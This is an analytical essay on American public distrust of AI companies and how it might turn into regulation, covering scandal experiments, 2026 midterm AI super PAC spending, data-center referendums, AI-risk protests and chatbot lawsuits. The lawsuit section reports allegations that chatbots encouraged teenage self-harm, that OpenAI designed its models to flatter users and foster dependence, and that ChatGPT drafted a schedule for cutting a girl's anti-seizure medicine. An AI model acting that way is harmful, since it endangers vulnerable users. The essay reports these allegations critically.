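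The officials in Aghion and colleagues' model are as dishonest as the producers, since they come from the same population. This assumption fits a country where people distrust nearly everyone, but a person who distrusts only AI companies expects harm from the companies and competent work from the officials. In the earlier example, her threshold for wanting regulation would be 0.2, compared with 0.4 for someone who thinks officials will let half the harm through. Distrust of one industry should therefore create more demand for rules than an equal amount of general distrust.

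The evidence that distrust of companies creates demand for regulation is mixed. In the World Values Survey, people who distrusted companies were more likely to call competition harmful, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the difference was only 0.10 for people who distrusted others in general. But general distrust was the better predictor of thinking that the economy runs badly in a democracy. *Banklash* (Culpepper, Jung and Lee, 2024) found that support for bank regulation was 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale for each step down in trust in banks. Lundgren and Tallberg found no comparable link for AI, though they asked about technology companies as a whole and controlled for perceived risk.

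Americans do not fit either case neatly, since they distrust AI companies about as much as other large industries and trust the federal government even less to use AI responsibly. They might therefore want a regulator independent of both, which could be why Navigator Research's respondents chose independent experts more often than a new federal agency. The model does not include independent experts as an option.

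The two kinds of distrust also change at different speeds. Aghion and colleagues treat general trust as something children learn at home, so it should change slowly. Trust in an industry can fall within a year, as Gallup found for large technology companies, and a scandal could cause such a fall.

### Quiet politics

In the model, people vote directly on regulation, but in real elections they choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so a politician can ignore what most voters want on a subject that few of them care about. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, calls this "quiet politics". Lobbyists have an advantage on technical subjects such as the rules for banks because few other people pay attention to them. An 86% majority for independent AI safety standards may have little effect if those people choose candidates based on the cost of living.

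A scandal could weaken the lobbyists' advantage by changing what people want or by making them care more about it. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely reported event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Most research on focusing events concerns disasters such as oil spills, but Culpepper and several co-authors have studied corporate scandals. They expect scandals to have an effect across party lines, because voters have few fixed opinions about technical regulation and do not usually think of a bank as Republican or Democratic.

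### Experiments with bank scandals

For *Banklash*, Culpepper and colleagues surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020 to record their starting views. About 17,500 of them took part in the first experiment between February and May. The researchers gave each person one article at random. Most articles described a real scandal at a bank in the reader's country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of customers. The comparison group read about the ordinary business of a company such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements about bank regulation, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale.

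The scandal article had five versions: a plain account, two that added comments from a party of the left or the right, one that focused on a victim, and one that described how banks had captured their regulators. All five raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, a small effect that is about the same as the difference between people one step apart in their trust in banks. An upbeat article about a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect, so good publicity may do little to reduce the demand for regulation.

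The version about capture is a useful test of Aghion and colleagues' idea. It raised support for regulation by 0.12 points, as much as the other versions, although an article about captured regulators should have put people off if they wanted regulation only from honest officials. Some of the effect may come from just one of the six statements, which condemned officials who take jobs at the banks they used to regulate, because this was part of the article's subject.

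Between August and October, the researchers repeated the capture version with different banks and scandals. The average effect fell to 0.06 points, with no significant effect in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the American result partly to the heated election campaign of September 2020, an explanation they offered after seeing the results. If they are right, a scandal may change fewer people's views during a campaign, when politicians have the most reason to listen to voters.

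### The Facebook experiment

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a similar experiment about a technology company scandal. In 2018, it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had gained access to private information on up to 87 million Facebook users. In March 2023, the researchers surveyed people's views in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. About ten days later, they invited the respondents to a second survey, in which each person read either an article about the scandal or a neutral article about a retailer. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

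The scandal article increased support for regulating technology companies in all four countries. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, because the largest technology companies are based there. Conservatives responded about as strongly as progressives in every country.

Reading about the scandal had a larger effect on salience, raising how important people said technology regulation was to them personally by 0.44 points, also on a five-point scale. Those who read about it were also more likely to say they would sign a petition, join a protest, contact a politician or look for more information, though this effect was not significant in France or Britain.

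Anger seems to explain much of this. Reading about the scandal raised anger by 1.58 points, and angrier people wanted more regulation. The researchers calculated that anger accounts for more than 99% of the article's effect on each outcome. That figure is uncertain because they randomly assigned the articles but could not randomly assign anger. Something else about the article, such as the new information in it, might have made people both angrier and keener on regulation. For salience, the published coefficients also imply a smaller share. Multiplying the article's effect on anger by anger's effect on salience gives about 0.31, or 70% of the total effect of 0.44.

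Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Culpepper and colleagues use this rise to argue that a scandal can create a majority across the political spectrum. But it compares the same people before and after, without subtracting any change among those who read the neutral article. Other news between the surveys, or answering the same questions twice, might have moved both groups. If strong support had also risen by 5 percentage points in the neutral group, for example, the scandal article would account for only 9 of the 14 percentage points. The causal estimates are the differences between the two groups, such as the 0.32 points in the United States.

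### How far the experiments carry over

Participants in both studies read one article at a researcher's request and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the results do not show whether the effect lasted even a week. Real scandals produce months of coverage, which could make the effect larger, but also denials, apologies and partisan arguments, which could cancel it. Participants who said they would contact a politician also may not have done so.

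The Facebook article also told readers that the company had escaped legal liability, so people may have been reacting to the lack of punishment as much as to the misuse of data. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that they kept the detail because real news stories usually contain a recent development. Anger at the lack of punishment could matter for AI, where many harms may not be clearly illegal, because an incident that no law covers might anger people more than one that ends in a conviction.

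It is also unclear whether a scandal has more effect on a public that already distrusts the industry. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the weak results in Switzerland to the Swiss trusting their banks more, which left less hidden resentment for a scandal to bring out. In the Facebook experiment, however, people who were already angry at technology firms changed their opinions less (0.125 points) than people who were not (0.316), probably because they already wanted strict regulation. If AI is similar, a scandal would do little to change the opinions of the many Americans who already distrust the leaders of AI companies, and would mainly make them care more about the issue.

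Events in 2026 fit that pattern loosely. Pessimism about AI barely changed after the Hugging Face hack, while AI rose quickly as a political priority over the year. The polls don't show how much of that rise the hack caused, and AI was in the news for many other reasons.

### From outrage to law

Culpepper and Lee make a broader argument in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), a book from Banklash, the research project behind the bank experiments. In a podcast interview about the book, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Lee said that politicians are used to the opinions that appear in regular polls and worry more about "latent opinion", the discontent that might turn into votes. A scandal brings out this discontent by giving everyone the same simple story at the same time, which makes people angry and shows them that others are angry too.

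For public outrage to lead to regulation, someone has to put forward a proposal. Culpepper and Lee call such people policy entrepreneurs and say that they are all persistent. One was a California property developer who was already campaigning for a privacy measure when the Facebook scandal broke. Another was Senator Carl Levin, whose hearings on Goldman Sachs helped get the Dodd-Frank financial reform through Congress in 2010.

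The effect of a scandal also depends on its timing. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how closely large technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. The European Parliament was then considering a privacy law that industry lobbyists had been weakening through amendments. Culpepper told Grossmann that the revelations turned it into the strictest privacy law in the world. The Obama administration had no bill ready. By the time it produced one, officials had consulted the technology companies at length, and the bill was too weak for privacy advocates and too strong for the companies. On this account, an AI scandal would help regulation most if a strong bill were already before Congress.

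Some scandals produce no agreement on what to do. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. But left-leaning media presented the case as a failure of regulation, while right-leaning media presented it as the moral failure of Bankman-Fried, a major Democratic donor. Their audiences drew different lessons. Agreement was even harder to reach on climate change, because most Americans already knew their party's position. When Culpepper and Lee showed people evidence that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming decades earlier, Democrats wanted more regulation and Republicans did not.

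The politics of AI regulation currently resemble those of banking more than those of climate change, since majorities of both parties want more regulation, but that might change. Culpepper and colleagues warn that a corporate scandal can become partisan if it involves a politically active chief executive, and several leaders of AI companies are now well known in Washington. A serious incident at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in public with an adviser to President Trump, might divide people as FTX did. Republicans could blame Amodei while Democrats blamed the lack of rules.

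Lee also conceded to Grossmann that the average effect of all corporate scandals on regulation might be small. He and Culpepper chose their cases to learn how a scandal can lead to reform, and included some failures for comparison. Their book is therefore more useful for learning what advocates of AI safety rules should have ready before a scandal than for estimating how likely a scandal is to produce a law.

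## Elections, protests and local votes on AI in 2026

Candidates for Congress differ on many issues, so a congressional election gives voters little chance to judge AI companies alone. In a local referendum on a data center, a large building full of computers that train and run AI models, people vote on a single project or rule, whether or not it is their main concern. The result usually binds the local government.

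The US referendums on AI on 3 November 2026 went almost entirely against the industry. The congressional results that day also look like a defeat for it, but they are much harder to interpret because Democrats won in a landslide.

### Who spent the money

Most AI campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from committees that want light regulation and $44.4 million from committees that want stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

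The largest network favoring light regulation is Leading the Future, which wants one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier AI companies and also has industry funding. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Even with this restriction, a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

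Gage describes a third camp, which she calls AI populists. Its two committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw support from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Both object mainly to who controls AI, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it.

The two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending against Bores did not elect an opponent of regulation.

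The technology writer Molly White suggested before the vote that the committees cared less about Bores himself than about warning other candidates. She told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Such a warning has a drawback for the committees, because lobbyists do best when few people are paying attention. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that the spending had made AI more visible to voters.

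Leading the Future sometimes avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement from its Republican arm that promoted a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won his nomination, but his victory is very weak evidence of what Republicans in his district think of AI.

Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, which fits that explanation, though the network says it is saving the money for 2028.

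### How the candidates did

A super PAC can have a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, advertised a win rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It entered three competitive races and lost them all. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The table lists the general-election candidates whom Gage names for each network.

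| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |

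All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First's Republicans won one of their five races, and Leading the Future's won none of their three. If voters had been rewarding candidates for taking the safety side, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better, but with so few races this difference means nothing. In Florida the two networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat, whom Leading the Future supported, won.

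The populist committees claim a perfect record because all eleven of their targets lost. Both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Tomorrow Together's spending in Ohio was also small compared with the other money in the race. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported that it spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and a Kansas senator combined. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won.

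Three days after the election, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) calls this their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) lists other reasons to have expected a Democratic victory: high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on the cost of gas, and the usual swing against the president's party. Isolating the effect of AI money would require comparing races that were alike except for the spending, which would be difficult because committees choose their races according to who they think can win.

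### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. In a seemingly opposite result, AI came last in a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, with 1% saying it drove their vote. Buchanan described the result in a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

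The two questions measure different things. The exit poll let voters rate an issue as major without ranking it against others, so they could rate data centers, prices, healthcare and President Trump all as major. Cygnal's figure, as Buchanan described it, measures what decided the vote. If 56 of 100 voters considered data centers a major factor but 55 of them cared more about something else, the first question would produce 56% and the second 1%. This is consistent with an October NBC poll in which only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

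The wording also differed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes its exit-poll result as being specifically about AI data centers, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the NBC poll the same way. According to Reason, voters' main concern about data centers is that they will raise electricity prices, so some voters who named the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centers in mind. The 56% therefore partly reflects anger about bills, and it does not measure how many voters want a law on frontier AI.

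Attempts to show that the issue changed votes have mostly lacked a proper comparison. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication (87%) were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. It doesn't give the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, being a booster made no difference.

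Researchers at the University of Massachusetts found in August that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their own communities. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they suggest that Republicans' links to the AI industry contributed to the party's losses. That is plausible, but Democrats would have voted for their party anyway, and CBS found that most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican.

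Democrats whose advertising concentrated on data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to figures that Reason cites. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had little to gain by attacking them. Democrats may also have run more of these ads in districts that were harder to win.

Politicians still seem to have treated the issue as dangerous. A Democratic adviser told the webinar that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Abbott lost anyway, to a Democrat who had called on him to impose a moratorium. Husted sponsored an unsuccessful bill to stop data centers from raising household electricity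 costs. An issue that decides few votes can still change what candidates promise, because they cannot be sure in advance how many it will decide.

### The votes on data centers

Voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, but not all of these votes restricted data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters passed 27 measures opposing or limiting development and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed it. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

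The approved measures vary a good deal in strength:

- Five places banned data centers completely, and twelve adopted partial bans, some of which cover only large facilities.
- Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums.
- Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would exceed a set limit on land (50 acres), electricity (20 megawatts) or daily water use (500,000 gallons).
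- Perry, Ohio, requires developers of the largest data centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and some other developments. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests.

These places don't represent the country well, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. But polls find similar views elsewhere. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, and 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

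Opponents of data centers succeed locally because developers need permission to build in a particular place, and a town's refusal stops the project there even if the industry has political support in Washington. A company doesn't need a town's permission to train a more dangerous model in an existing data center, so people who worry about the model can't block it in the same way.

### What the bans do for safety

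Voters complain about data centers' noise, their use of water, electricity and land, and the strain they put on local grids, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and utility costs. These are real harms, and a ban prevents them in the town that adopts it. None of the measures that Bonatesta describes requires anyone to test a model, report an incident or protect a model from theft.

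A data center ban could still improve safety indirectly if it slowed the training of frontier models. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest training runs need far more power than that, so they can't take place in these towns, but companies can build elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser at Newsweek's webinar, pointed out that parts of the country are still looking for economic development. Seventeen local bans probably have little effect on the national supply of computing power beyond some delay and extra cost.

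Statewide moratoriums would have more effect, but might push construction to other states, or abroad, where American safety law would be harder to enforce. A shortage of computing power would not necessarily slow the most dangerous work either, because a company might restrict customers' use of its existing models and keep training the next one.

Data center votes may be more useful for building a coalition. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that restricted data centers. He thought wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centers "soulless" and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Respondents to Buchanan's survey also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers, as well as on health insurers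 and drug companies. Someone who first went to a council meeting about her water supply might later support a law on testing AI models, particularly if the same company is involved.

But the anger could also be used up on issues other than AI safety. A legislator can respond to complaints about electricity bills by making data centers pay for grid upgrades, and tell voters he has stood up to the AI industry. Frontier AI companies would probably accept that more readily than a regulator that could block a model.

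Among politicians, data centers may divide an existing coalition. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Safety advocates who tie their cause to data centers would gain an issue on which voters of both parties agree, but they would risk losing Republican legislators who might otherwise have supported a safety bill. That risk may look tolerable because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but a bill still needs the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

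### Protests over catastrophic risk

A few groups protest because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe and under democratic control. It keeps to legal methods such as demonstrations and letters to legislators. Stop AI, a smaller group based near San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

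These protests have been tiny compared with the votes on data centers. In June 2025, PauseAI brought several dozen people to Google DeepMind's London office to complain that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter on the same subject that PauseAI had organized. The letter shows that a small group can get politicians' attention, but it is poor evidence that the group changed Google's conduct, because Google had published a safety report on the model before the demonstration.

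Disruptive protests have produced fewer visible results. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that lasted about a month. He asked the company to stop developing frontier AI, and it did not. A protester like him cannot force a company to stop, and can only hope to influence people with power over it, such as legislators, customers or employees.

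### When radical acts help moderates

Disruptive protesters may also affect how people see the moderates who share their cause, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public sees the whole movement as extreme.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants in each experiment read the same description of a moderate group, and also read about a second group whose tactics and demands varied. Support for the moderate group was higher when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not increase support. If the result applies to AI, Stop AI's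 blockades would help PauseAI more than Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a real protest. The researchers surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so something else might explain part of the link.

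Support for a moderate group does not necessarily change the law, and violence can seriously hurt a cause in elections. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to local politics. He found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%. News coverage and political debate had shifted from civil rights to the control of disorder.

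These results are easier to reconcile if the public can tell the groups apart. The experiments described each group separately, so people could reject one and support the other. But most Americans have no opinion even of Anthropic and have probably never heard of PauseAI, so they might blame an attack on everyone who opposes AI companies. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an apparent threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI. The group said it had cut ties with him and remained committed to nonviolence, but someone who saw only the headline would not have known that.

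Opponents of data centers have the most to lose from violence. Majorities in both parties support them, and they are already winning votes, so they have little need for a radical flank to make them look moderate. An attack on a construction site could turn a local argument about water and electricity bills into one about public order, which they would be much less likely to win.

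## What lawsuits can and cannot force AI companies to do

One family can sue an AI company and force it to respond in court, whereas a referendum needs a majority. A judge first decides whether the law allows the claim. If it does, each side must hand over relevant documents, a stage American lawyers call discovery. Most cases that get this far end in a settlement, and a few reach a jury. Any payment gives other companies and their insurers an idea of what similar conduct could cost them, which may lead them to change what they do. Lawsuits over chatbots have tested the early stages much more than the later ones.

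### The first rulings

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Setzer had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier model. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

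The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would justify a remedy. Conway let most of the case proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), and decided three points that matter for later suits:

- The company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.
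- Character.AI counts as a product where a claim concerns the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where it concerns ideas expressed in the app, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported.
- Google could be liable for aiding and abetting. Its staff had studied the dangers of the earlier model, and it had supplied computing services fitted to Character.AI's needs.

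She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism.

The ruling on Google could unintentionally discourage safety research. Garcia used the company's internal safety research to argue that it knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise other companies to do less of that research or write less of it down.

Whether a chatbot's output is speech is a question of law, and distrust of AI companies should not influence the answer. The free-speech group FIRE calls Judge Conway's treatment of the question "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope. A higher court could still side with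 the companies in another case.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. They claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair business practices. Their lawyers alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

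Many more suits have followed. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. The claims now extend to medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. On 1 December 2026, the San Francisco families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

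### Settlements and product changes

Garcia's case never went to trial because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others, without disclosing the terms. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes the settled suits as accusing the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. A secret settlement has little effect beyond the case itself, because rivals and insurers can't see the amount paid and the public rarely sees what the lawyers found in discovery.

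The companies changed their products before any court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued it. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters two months later. It is hard to say how far the lawsuits caused these changes, since the companies also faced a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing in September 2025. But the lawsuits helped to produce the hearing. Garcia (2025) testified there and attached the company's motion to dismiss her case to her written statement.

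Voluntary changes are also easy to undo. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, pointed out that Character.AI's limits on minors did not bind the company and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Insurers have responded mainly by trying to avoid covering AI risk. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Excluding these claims leaves companies to decide how careful to be, whereas charging careless companies more would give them a reason to be careful.

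### Where distrust enters

Public distrust affects lawsuits most directly through juries, which decide whether a safer design was feasible, whether a warning was adequate and how much to award. Going by September's Quinnipiac poll, about nine people on a randomly picked jury of twelve would distrust the leaders of AI companies. Lawyers can remove jurors who admit they can't be fair, but a low opinion of technology executives is not usually enough. Distrust can also raise the cost of settlements, because a company that expects a hostile jury will pay more to avoid a trial.

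Voters also elect the attorneys general in 43 states. On 14 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterms, eight of them, seven Republicans and one Democrat (Arizona's Kris Mayes), sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that Florida had sued in June. It suggests that a settlement with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media had made the states more eager to sue.

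The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to flatter users and make them dependent. Such claims are often easier to prove than wrongful death, because consumer protection law generally lets a state seek penalties for a deceptive statement without proving that it caused a particular injury.

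Some of the allegations come close to frontier safety. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. But most of the states' examples concern suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice. Elected officials have good reason to start with harm to children, because voters understand it immediately and few would reward a suit over weak protection against model theft.

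Publicity can also help an attorney general who has not sued. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield announced a court-appointed monitor for Character.AI's user data one day after he launched a "Keeping Kids Safe" initiative (Nguyen 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). His political interest does not make the monitor less useful.

### What the states could not get from Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that lawsuits brought it down. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI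 Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The states had been negotiating with Character.AI over child safety and privacy, but the talks failed before the company filed for bankruptcy, and only Kentucky had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions the states then wanted any buyer to meet, including proper age checks, limits on minors' chats, the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions.

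By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, which covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The states said nothing in the deal would make the buyer honor requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The judge approved the lead bidder, a company only days old, after Character.AI agreed to reveal who was behind the bidder.

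That bidder won the auction with an offer worth over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a license, according to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). In early December the states were still objecting ahead of a court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge could still impose conditions, but bankruptcy law exists largely to get creditors paid, so the states have less leverage than they would over a solvent company that wants to stay in business.

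### A $1.5 billion payment

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

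The authors' complaint was about copying, so the settlement did not require Anthropic to test a model differently, delay a release or improve its security. A company responds to a payment by changing whatever led to it, and this one gave Anthropic a reason to buy the books. The payment did not threaten the business either. It came to less than 1% of Anthropic's value, which investors had put at $183 billion a few days earlier.

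A large payment is therefore poor evidence that the courts are making AI safer. The plaintiffs' complaint and the settlement's effect on the company's behavior matter more. The 1998 state tobacco settlement, for example, restricted advertising as well as requiring payments. Attorneys general often seek restrictions like these, while a family's lawyers may have little choice but to accept money.

### Why liability fits catastrophic risk badly

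A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. This is difficult even when the case involves one chatbot and one user whose conversations the company has stored. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that social media companies want jurors to hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of the teenagers suing them. The companies presumably want to suggest another cause for the harm.

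An AI developer sued over a biological attack could point to the attacker, to the laboratory that sold the materials, and to published papers and rival models that might have given the same help. If an autonomous agent caused damage by itself, there would be no human attacker to blame. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

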